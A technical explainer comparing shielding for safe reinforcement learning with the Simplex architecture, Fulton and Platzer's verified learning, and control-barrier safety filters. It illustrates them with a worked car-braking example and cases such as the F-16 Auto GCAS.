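# How shielding relates to the Simplex architecture, verified safe reinforcement learning and control barrier functions

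## What a shield does and what it assumes

A shield is a program that sits between a machine-learning controller and the machine it controls, and blocks actions that would lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. Engineers compute it in advance from a precise statement of the rule and a formal model of how the machine and its surroundings can behave. Shields are a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking an untrusted controller while the system runs and overriding it when safety requires. Three other methods also sit between the controller and the machine: Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer's Justified Speculative Control, and filters built on control barrier functions. In all four, the untrusted controller can be as complicated as its designers want, because the safety argument depends on a smaller, separate component.

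The untrusted controller usually comes from reinforcement learning. This learned controller, which the literature often calls an "agent", observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. To learn which actions lead to higher rewards, it has to explore, which means trying some actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

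Penalising such a learner heavily for every crash does not guarantee safety. During training, the learner has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that has stopped exploring and picks only what it rates best may still pick something unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) tried the penalty approach on a simulated robot that had to visit coloured regions of a nine-by-nine grid without hitting walls. The unshielded learners, including the one with large penalties, accumulated negative rewards, but the shielded learner never did.

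### A car and a wall

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses an example small enough to work by hand. A car drives straight at a wall. Its position x1 is negative on the road and 0 at the wall. Its speed towards the wall is x2, and the controller sets the acceleration u between −1 (full braking) and 1. The safety rule is x1 ≤ 0.

The states that satisfy the rule at this moment form the constraint set. It includes states that are already hopeless: a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not broken the rule yet. What a safety mechanism needs is the safe set, a part of the constraint set that the system can be kept inside for ever. For the car it follows from the stopping distance. Braking at rate 1 from speed x2 takes x2²/2 units of road, and the car has −x1 units left, so for x2 > 0 the safe states are those with

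x2² ≤ −2·x1.

A car that is standing still or backing away (x2 ≤ 0) is safe anywhere on its side of the wall. A car moving toward the wall is safe up to a speed limit, which is 4 at position −8 and 3 at −4.5. Together, these states are the car's largest safe set.

### How to compute a shield

A line of algebra gives the car's safe set, but most systems have no known formula for theirs, so a shield's designers use a program to search for it. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a synthesised shield to a system, and in 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning.

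The designers first build a finite model of the world that includes only what affects safety. They then treat the model as a game in which the controller chooses its actions and the environment chooses whatever the model leaves open, such as wind or another vehicle's movements. The analysis assumes that the environment makes the worst choice. A program marks every state that breaks the safety rule. It then marks every state where, for each action the controller could take, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state. The marking takes time proportional to the size of the model.

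The car fits this scheme if it makes one decision a second and has only the actions 1, 0 and −1. Each second the position changes by x2 + u/2 and the speed by u, so a grid of half-unit positions and whole-number speeds captures the motion exactly. The first pass marks (−1, 3), since even full braking carries the car to 1.5, beyond the wall. The second pass marks (−4.5, 4), because braking leads to (−1, 3) and the other two actions leave the car farther forward and moving faster. When the marking stops, the unmarked grid points are exactly those that satisfy the formula.

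Now put the car at x1 = −8 with speed x2 = 3.

| Action | State after one second | Speed limit there | Shield's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−4.5, 4) | 3 | block |
| 0 | (−5, 3) | about 3.16 | permit |
| −1 | (−5.5, 2) | about 3.32 | permit |

Suppose the controller coasts. At (−5, 3), (−2.5, 2) and (−1, 1), only braking remains on the list, and the car stops at −0.5. The shield fully determines the controller's action only in these last three seconds, when braking is the only way to avoid the wall.

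Real measurements do not fall exactly on grid points, so a sound shield may have to rule out some safe states. Suppose each grid cell spans one unit of position and one of speed. A car at position −7.8 with speed 3.1 is safe by the formula, but its cell also contains unsafe states close to (−7, 4), so the shield has to treat the whole cell as dangerous. Finer cells rule out fewer safe states but make the model bigger.

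Unlike in the car example, the environment also makes moves in the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The complete game has 602 states.

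Solving a game is one way to obtain a shield. Theorem proving, the route of Fulton and Platzer, is another.

### Offering a list or replacing an action

A shield can act before or after the learned controller chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, which at (−8, 3) is 0 and −1. Several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield checks the controller's proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the controller proposes 1 at (−8, 3), the shield sends the car 0 or −1 instead. Post-shields work with almost any learner, but a poorly chosen replacement can slow learning. Alshiekh and colleagues let the controller rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

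Replacing an action also complicates training, because the reward that follows was earned by an action the controller did not choose. The designers can either penalize the rejected action or give it the reward that the substitute earned. If they give it the substitute's reward, the controller may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because nothing bad follows from them. A penalty does not guarantee that the controller will stop either, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

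### The guarantee and its conditions

The system never breaks the rule, in training or afterwards, whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that the model covers everything the environment can do, the shield can observe the state, and the system starts inside the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this. They also prove a property they call minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

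A shield's safety guarantee depends mainly on the accuracy of its model. Suppose worn brakes deliver only half the deceleration assumed in the model. A car at (−8, 3) then needs 9 units to stop but has only 8. The shield still offers coasting there, although a crash is already certain. This limit is explicit in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, where any run in which the environment departs from the model counts as a win for the controller's side. The proof therefore covers nothing that happens after such a departure.

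The condition on observation is also hard to meet. When sensors show only part of the state, computing an exact shield becomes very hard or impossible, so designers use cautious shields that block some safe actions. The starting state matters too, since a car that starts at (−4.5, 4) has no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend setting a default action for such states, such as braking or landing.

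Shields often help learning as well. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels a step, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, and had eight sensors that detected walls less than 60 pixels away. The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the experiment ended after about 150 episodes. Because the simulated car moves exactly 3 pixels a step, there is little room for error in the shield's model, so the result is better evidence about learning speed than about safety on a road.

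### When some risk has to be accepted

Some systems cannot guarantee safety in the worst case. A drone flying among buildings in gusty wind may have no action that rules out every crash, so a worst-case shield would block all its actions. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model that includes probabilities. It permits an action if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible from then on.

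Könighofer and colleagues tested thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% on a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%. The shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew the long way around a building and ended with a lower reward. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, and it stayed a little further from the walls and learned faster than an unshielded drone.

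The shield applies the threshold to each decision separately, so the total risk can exceed it. In an example from the same review, a controller makes four decisions, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the threshold is 10%. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the risk from that point on would be only 10% if the controller chose harmless actions afterwards. A controller that takes the risky action all four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

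*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a cleverer shield could not fully repair this without becoming needlessly strict. For example, chance might send the system to one of two states with equal probability, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one, under a rule that allows a total risk of 50%. A controller that would take the fatal action in only one of the states obeys the rule, but one that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the state that came up, so when a controller chooses the fatal action there, the shield cannot tell which of the two controllers it is. It must either block a controller that obeys the rule or allow one that breaks it.

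Heck and colleagues respond with shields that keep the total risk under the threshold and become more permissive as they process more recorded histories, though they may need a great many histories. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court and colleagues, 2025) also provides a strict guarantee, in both training and testing, if the probabilities relevant to safety are known.

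### How far shields have reached robots and cars

Much of the research on shielding still uses small simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) packages the whole procedure as software and demonstrates it on grids with lava tiles and a pursuer. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves fast-changing continuous environments and real autonomous systems to future work.

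The size of the state space is a large part of the reason. At 100 cells per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 cells, and a machine with six variables has a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that current methods can handle up to billions of states. One response is to define the shield directly over continuous states and actions. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) consider this essential for real robots.

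The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies a probabilistic shield to automated valet parking and describes this as the first use of the technique in a realistic driving simulation. The tests ran only in Prescan, a commercial simulator. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) designed a shield that enforces a minimum time gap between vehicles when connected cars change lanes. Its guarantee comes from control barrier functions and a set of rules, an example of how loosely people now use the word "shield".

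The best hardware evidence here comes from a robot arm in *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), though its method is also a shield only in a loose sense. The program checks for collisions at every step rather than solving a game in advance. It samples about a thousand arm positions near the current one and uses a physics simulator to find those that collide. It trims the region until a statistical test indicates that less than 2% of it is in collision, and then shortens the proposed movement to fit inside.

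X-Safe was tested on an arm that had learned a pick-and-place task without an obstacle and then had one placed in its path, with 25 runs in each setting. Without X-Safe, the arm hit the obstacle in every run and completed the task in 52% of them. With X-Safe, it hit nothing and completed the task in 44% of runs, but the average time for a successful run rose from 54 to 97 seconds. The failures came mostly from a loop in which the learned controller pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the safeguard pushed it back.

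The drop from 25 collisions to none is large, but 25 clean runs alone cannot rule out a true collision rate of about one in nine. The model is also less demanding than the car's. It contains joint positions but no speeds, and it treats obstacles as stationary between updates, so it cannot represent moving too fast to stop.

### The parts that shields share with other safety filters

The arm's sampling program and the car's grid have the same three parts. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use "safety filter" for any component that watches a controller and changes its commands when safety requires. They show that every such filter with a valid proof contains a safe fallback, a monitor and an intervention rule. The fallback is a way of acting that keeps the system safe, starting from its current state. The monitor passes a proposed action only if the fallback would still work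 afterward. The intervention rule determines what happens to an action that fails this test.

These definitions imply a theorem: if the fallback passes the monitor's test in the starting state, the system stays safe for all time under any learned controller. This is because every action the monitor allows leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works, so there is always at least one acceptable action at the next step. The guarantee holds only within the bounds of the model.

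For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the monitor checks whether the next state satisfies x2² ≤ −2·x1. A shield intervenes by removing the action from the list of allowed ones or by substituting another. The Simplex architecture switches the car to a backup controller, and a filter built on a control barrier function solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceptable command closest to the one proposed. The fallback may never run, because a controller that always slows down in time keeps full braking available without using it.

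## The Simplex architecture and its backup controller

Simplex is twenty years older than the first shields, and its inventors wanted to solve a different problem, which was how to change a control system's software while the system is running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The improvement needed only small software changes and had worked on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

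Many critical systems already ran copies of their software on several computers and used the majority's output. But copies share the same bugs, and majority voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Their solution allows a new controller to send quite different commands from the old one, as long as both keep the machine within the same safety limits. If the new controller breaks those limits, a trusted controller takes over.

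They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked without making the balancing worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to a chemical deposition process used to make semiconductors.

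### Why a command is harder to check than a sorted list

Suppose engineers have a verified bubble sort, which is simple but slow, and a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* shows how to use the fast program safely. The program can rearrange the list only through a small verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. When the program finishes, the component checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

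A control command often has no such test. A monitor may be unable to tell whether a requested acceleration is correct, but it can predict where the command would take the machine and check whether a trusted controller could still recover from there. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might put the machine beyond recovery and accept all others. Bad commands can therefore pass, such as those that make a car creep towards the wall at a tenth of its safe speed.

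### The switching rule and its proof

A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a backup controller, and a monitor that switches control of the machine between them. Sha set out the general idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

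The switching rule depends on the backup controller's safe set. Every state in this set satisfies the safety rule, and once the system is in the set, the backup controller's commands keep it there. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the requested command would produce. If that state is in the set, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

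The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in the safe set at some step. If the switch passes the requested command, the next state is in the set because the monitor has checked that. If the switch sends the backup command, the next state is in the set because the backup controller keeps the machine there. So a machine that starts in the set stays in it. As with a shield, this guarantee holds for any untrusted controller, but only if the model is right.

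Some designs test only the current state. They need a margin because the machine keeps moving until the next test. For the car moving towards the wall, let h = −2·x1 − x2², which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The backup controller must take over when h falls below a small positive margin. Hobbs and colleagues give this rule correctly in their step-by-step algorithm but reverse the inequality in one example. As printed, that example would run the backup controller deep inside the set and make it release control near the edge.

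### Two ways to test whether the backup could recover

Designers can compute the safe set in advance, often with a Lyapunov function. This is a function of the state that is zero at a chosen resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while a given controller is running. Because the value only decreases, a machine that starts below a given value stays below it, just as a ball rolling down the side of a bowl never rises above its starting height. If every state below that value satisfies the safety rule, those states form a safe set for that controller.

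Hobbs and colleagues work through an example that has the car's equations of motion but a different rule. Measure x1 from a mark on the road, and require both x1 and x2 to stay between −1 and 1. The backup controller pulls the car towards the mark with u = −x1 − x2. Ignoring the limit on acceleration, the function

V = 1.2·x1² + 0.2·x1·x2 + 1.1·x2²

changes at the rate −0.2·x1² − 2·x2², which is negative everywhere except at rest on the mark. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so the monitor has only one formula to evaluate. The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states, however. A car at rest at x1 = 0.95 would return safely to the mark, but V is about 1.08 there and the monitor would reject the state.

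Finding a good Lyapunov function is usually difficult. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) instead derives the switching test automatically from a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states a controller can reach from the unsafe ones. On a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, the test triggered the switch to the backup controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

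Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller's manoeuvre while the machine runs, starting from the predicted next state. It accepts the command if the simulated machine satisfies the safety rule throughout and ends somewhere it can stay, such as at a standstill for a car or in a holding circle for an aeroplane. Two seconds of full braking from (−5.5, 2) bring the car to rest at −3.5, but the same braking from (−4.5, 4) takes it through the wall.

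Simulation works better for machines with many variables and for changing surroundings, because designers can update the simulation without recomputing a whole set. But prediction errors tend to grow over longer manoeuvres, and a simulation that checks only sampled moments can miss a violation between them. If the model includes disturbances such as wind, the monitor must also account for every path they could produce, which takes more computation than following a single path.

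### Abrupt braking and the return of control

Suppose the car is again at (−8, 3), the backup is full braking, and the untrusted controller commands full acceleration every second. The switch rejects the first command, as the shield did, and sends −1 instead. Coasting would also have been safe, but a basic Simplex switch can choose only between the untrusted controller's command and the backup's. One second later the car is at (−5.5, 2), and the switch rejects full acceleration again.

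| Second | State | State if the request passes | Speed limit there | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−8, 3) | (−4.5, 4) | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | (−5.5, 2) | (−3, 3) | about 2.45 | −1 |
| 2 | (−4, 1) | (−2.5, 2) | about 2.24 | 1 |
| 3 | (−2.5, 2) | (0, 3) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | past the wall | −1 |

The car brakes hard, accelerates hard and brakes hard again before stopping at −0.5. This design is unlatched, meaning the untrusted controller regains control as soon as its request passes the test. Such switching can wear out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition holds. If that condition is a complete stop, the car brakes for three seconds and comes to rest at −3.5.

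In the original Simplex, a single unrecoverable command switched the new controller off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This makes sense for a faulty upgrade, which somebody has to repair anyway. It suits a learned controller less well, because one bad command would end its part in the mission. Designers can instead return control once the machine is well inside the safe set, or blend the two controllers' commands near the edge. Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual by design.

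### How Simplex differs from a shield

For this car, the Simplex safe set is the same as the shield's, because no strategy stops the car sooner than full braking. The sets would differ if the designers chose a backup controller that brakes at half strength to make stops gentler for passengers. That controller needs x2² units of road to stop from speed x2, which is 9 units from speed 3, so (−8, 3) is outside its safe set. The monitor would have to intervene before the car reached that state, even though full braking could still stop the car from there. Shield synthesis avoids this unnecessarily early intervention by considering every strategy in its finite model. Simplex is limited to what one given controller can do, but it doesn't require listing all the states.

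Sha also considers the computer that runs the backup controller. Faults in the untrusted software must not corrupt the backup controller or the switch, and the backup controller must run on time and keep working under the faults the designers have assumed. In the 1995 design, untrusted programs run in separate memory and communicate with the rest of the system only through the trusted component. That component can also have higher priority on the processor, so that an endless loop in the new software cannot prevent the trusted component from running. The three assumptions that Alshiekh and colleagues list for shields concern the environment, its model and the learner's inputs. They do not cover the computer that runs the shield, although a shield cannot protect the system if it crashes.

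Shields and Simplex appear to have separate origins, despite their resemblance. Alshiekh and colleagues cite no work on Simplex. They build on the earlier shield of Bloem and colleagues and on reactive synthesis, a field that generates programs automatically from logical specifications. They also compare a shield to a teacher who gives a learner advice only when necessary. The missing citation does not rule out influence, but Hobbs and colleagues note that people in many fields have independently reinvented runtime assurance, under names such as sandboxing and conflict resolution.

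Research on the Simplex architecture and on shielding has since overlapped. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compares its design with shields. Nils Jansen co-wrote both that paper and several of the shielding papers that Heck and colleagues cite.

### Retraining the controller, or doing without a trusted backup

Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller while the backup controller runs the machine. The learned controller keeps producing commands during this time, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulator computes what each command would have done, and any command that would have taken the machine out of the safe set receives a large penalty. Neural Simplex automatically returns control to the learned controller when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary or, in another version, when a simulation predicts no further switch in the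 near future.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover driving to a target among 12 obstacles. The backup controller braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and drove on. Before retraining, the learned controller proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After about 71,000 updates, it did so in 8 runs, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so these figures apply only to that layout.

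Another of their experiments helps answer whether a learner should be penalised when a safety mechanism replaces its action. On a simulated pendulum, they trained some learners only on the safe replacements and penalised others for their own unsafe proposals. In 1,000 test runs each, the learners trained only on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command every time, while the penalised learners never did. This is good evidence that a learner shown only the replacements may come to depend on them, though it does not make the safety mechanism unnecessary.

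*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller. The system always stores a complete plan that it has already checked. For the car at (−8, 3), the stored plan might be to brake for three seconds and then stand still. If the untrusted controller's next command is to coast, the backup controller computes a new plan that starts with coasting and continues with three seconds of braking. The monitor simulates this plan, finds that the car stops safely at −0.5, and stores it in place of the old one. If the command is full acceleration, no continuation avoids the wall, so the monitor keeps the old plan and sends that plan's first command to the car.

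The safety proof is also by induction. It assumes that the first stored plan is safe. The monitor replaces the stored plan only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command runs. The system therefore stays safe even if the backup controller makes mistakes or produces no plan, as long as the monitor and its model are correct.

In the largest test of Black-Box Simplex, 15 simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle 90,000 feet across. The backup plans came from neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system that researchers had mostly analysed with two aircraft. On their own, the networks let two of the aircraft collide. With Black-Box Simplex, the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500. The simulation had 240 variables, far too many for a shield computed on a grid. But a real formation would need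 a much larger buffer than half a foot, because no model predicts the flight of 15 aircraft that precisely.

### Aircraft, and a few cars

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha calls this a fine example of using simplicity to control complexity, but does not say that Boeing took the design from Simplex.

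The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects a human pilot from flying into the ground. The US Air Force's F-16s have carried it since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues class it as a Simplex design with a simulated recovery test. The system predicts the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

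In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and the system does not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This gives up the unconditional guarantee of the Simplex proof so that pilots will keep the system on. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

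In a 1995 study of how late the system should act, pilots flew at the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. They don't count an activation after that limit as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The standards organisation ASTM has published F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The standard builds on Simplex, and a second edition allows other kinds of filter. It also allows several recovery controllers, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. The switch then has to choose between them when two dangers arise at once. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, so it might cross a virtual fence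 to avoid hitting the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list Simplex designs for road vehicles, all of them research projects on lane keeping or on avoiding collisions during lane changes. They also list emergency braking and driver assistance as other names for runtime assurance, but a system that brakes for the driver is not necessarily a Simplex system. For the proof to apply, the system must brake while it can still prevent the crash, and some emergency brakes may act only in time to make the crash less severe.

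Crenshaw used Simplex in a laboratory where nine computer-controlled cars sometimes collided because the vision system got their positions wrong. After a Simplex design was added, the vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time in trials, and a car stopped whenever its position was too uncertain.

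## Fulton and Platzer's verified reinforcement learning

The Simplex proof depends on the backup controller keeping the machine inside its safe set. Someone has to prove this from the physics of each machine, and an algebra mistake would invalidate the guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer have a computer check the proof, then derive from it the tests that restrict a reinforcement learner while it runs. They call the method Justified Speculative Control (JSC).

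### How to prove that the car is safe

JSC describes software and physics in one language, using hybrid programs. These combine ordinary program steps, such as setting a variable or testing a condition, with differential equations that describe how fast each quantity changes. A hybrid program can also leave choices open, so a program for a controller can list the permitted actions without specifying which one to take. A proof about that program covers every controller that takes only those actions.

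A safety claim in this language, which belongs to a logic called differential dynamic logic, has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

Here ctrl is the controller's choice of action and plant is the motion that follows. The star means the two repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the system starts in a state satisfying init, every state it can reach satisfies safe. For the car driving towards the wall, the parts could be as follows.

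| Part | Meaning for the car |
|---|---|
| init | x2 ≥ 0 and x2² ≤ −2·x1 |
| ctrl | set u to −1, or to any value up to 1 that still lets the car stop in time if it brakes fully one second later |
| plant | position changes at rate x2 and speed at rate u, for at most one second or until the car stops |
| safe | x1 ≤ 0 |

The motion can last any time up to a second, so the claim also covers every instant between decisions.

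KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of such a proof. It can find some steps automatically, but no algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so people have to do part of the work. Fulton and Platzer explain this limit in *Safe AI for CPS*, a review of their work on computer-controlled machines. In particular, the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies the safety rule and remains true each time the loop runs.

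The car's invariant is h ≥ 0, where h = −2·x1 − x2² as before. It holds at the start because of init, and it implies x1 ≤ 0 because x2² cannot be negative. While the car moves forward, h changes at the rate −2·x2·(1 + u). Under full braking this rate is zero, so h stays constant. Under any other command h falls, so it is lowest at the end of the motion, and ctrl permits the command only if h would still be non-negative after a full second.

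### Two monitors and a learner

ModelPlex, an algorithm in KeYmaera X, turns the verified model into formulas that a computer can evaluate while the machine runs. It also produces a proof that these formulas match the model.

The controller monitor tests whether ctrl permits a proposed action. At (−8, 3) it rejects full acceleration and accepts coasting and braking, as the shield did. It also accepts gentle acceleration up to about 0.14, because it evaluates a formula on exact numbers and does not need a grid or a short list of actions.

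The model monitor tests whether the last change of state agrees with the model. If the car is at position x1 with speed x2 and applies acceleration u, then one second later its position should be x1 + x2 + u/2 and its speed x2 + u.

JSC can combine these monitors with any reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, it first applies the model monitor to the previous step. If the test passes, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts; otherwise it may choose any action. The machine then carries out the action, and the learner updates its estimates.

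Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper guarantees that every state visited during learning satisfies the safety rule. It requires a valid proof of the formula, an initial state that satisfies init, and a learner that observes the full state. The model of the environment must also be accurate, meaning that whenever ctrl permits an action, plant allows the real outcome.

Under these conditions the model monitor never fails, so the learner takes only permitted actions. The proof therefore covers every real step, and the invariant holds throughout by the same kind of induction as in the Simplex proof.

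The theorem has a loophole because the learning process, as formally defined, ends if no action is permitted, whereas a real car would keep moving. Designers therefore also have to show that ctrl always permits at least one action. The car's model meets this requirement because it always permits braking.

### The cruise control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting or losing it. The learner could increase, decrease or maintain the relative speed. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. These are the results after 100,000 training steps.

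| Learner and simulator | Crashed | Fell behind | Held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSC, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Q-learning alone, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| JSC, 5% errors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Q-learning alone, 5% errors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the zero in the first row, since the simulator followed the model. But the policy lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states. The verified model always permits the follower to drop back, and it permits a steady relative speed only if that speed is zero.

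Fulton and Platzer also observe that JSC learned more efficiently, because it held steady more often. But the comparison is weak because plain Q-learning had barely learned anything. It crashed from 10,644 starting states after 1,000 training steps and from 10,492 after 100,000.

In the runs with errors, the simulator shortened the gap between the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5%, an error the model did not allow for. JSC crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on the length of training. Fulton and Platzer attribute all these crashes to the injected errors.

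They also tried a version that, once the model monitor has failed, rewards the learner for bringing the system back to states where the model is accurate. Crashes fell from 41 to 34 at 50% perturbation and from 3 to 2 at 5%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### What happens when the brakes are weak

Suppose the car's brakes decelerate it at only 0.7. Braking for one second from (−8, 3) takes it to (−5.35, 2.3) instead of the predicted (−5.5, 2). The model monitor's check fails, so JSC allows the learner to accelerate. One second of full acceleration takes the car to (−2.55, 3.3), where even perfect brakes would need more than 5 units to stop it. If it had kept braking, it would have stopped at about −1.57.

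Fulton and Platzer adopt the rule because only the model justified the restriction. Once observations contradict the model, the permitted actions are no longer proven safe, while reinforcement learning can still work without an accurate model.

The car example supports part of this argument. If JSC had kept enforcing the controller monitor at (−5.35, 2.3), it would have blocked acceleration but permitted coasting. One second of coasting leads to (−3.05, 2.3), where the weak brakes need about 3.8 units to stop the car. So the old restrictions are not safe either. But this does not justify allowing every action, because switching to full braking, as a Simplex system could, would have saved the car.

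The model monitor can also detect a fault too late. If the car coasts from (−8, 3), it reaches (−5, 3) exactly as predicted, because coasting does not use the brakes. It now needs about 6.4 units to stop but has only 5, so a crash is certain before any measurement could have revealed the fault.

In their review, Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the guarantee is lost outside the model unless the size of the deviation has a known limit. One remedy is to include that limit in the model from the start, as they do in a braking model with a bounded disturbance. If the car's designers allow for brakes as weak as 0.7, the safe states are those with x2² ≤ −1.4·x1. The controller monitor then rejects coasting at (−8, 3), and the car brakes in time. However, a car with good brakes also has to slow down earlier.

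### Learning which model is right

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the algorithm discards the candidates whose model monitors fail. If one of the original candidates is accurate, the algorithm never discards it, and its controller monitor keeps the system safe.

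If one candidate model has full brakes and the other has brakes of 0.7, the car at (−8, 3) may not coast, because coasting would be unsafe under the second model. The car brakes, and one second later its position and speed show which model is wrong. If the brakes turn out to have full strength, the car may coast from then on. A variant of the algorithm chooses safe actions that distinguish the candidates.

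Fulton and Platzer also wrote procedures that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjusting the controller's limits to match. Designers can then generate candidate models without proving each one from scratch.

In a cruise control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the new method had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than JSC over 1,000 training episodes, and a higher reward. However, the guarantee depends on the correct model being among the candidates. If the brakes deliver 0.6, one second of braking rules out both of the car's models, and the basic algorithm as published then permits every action, as JSC does.

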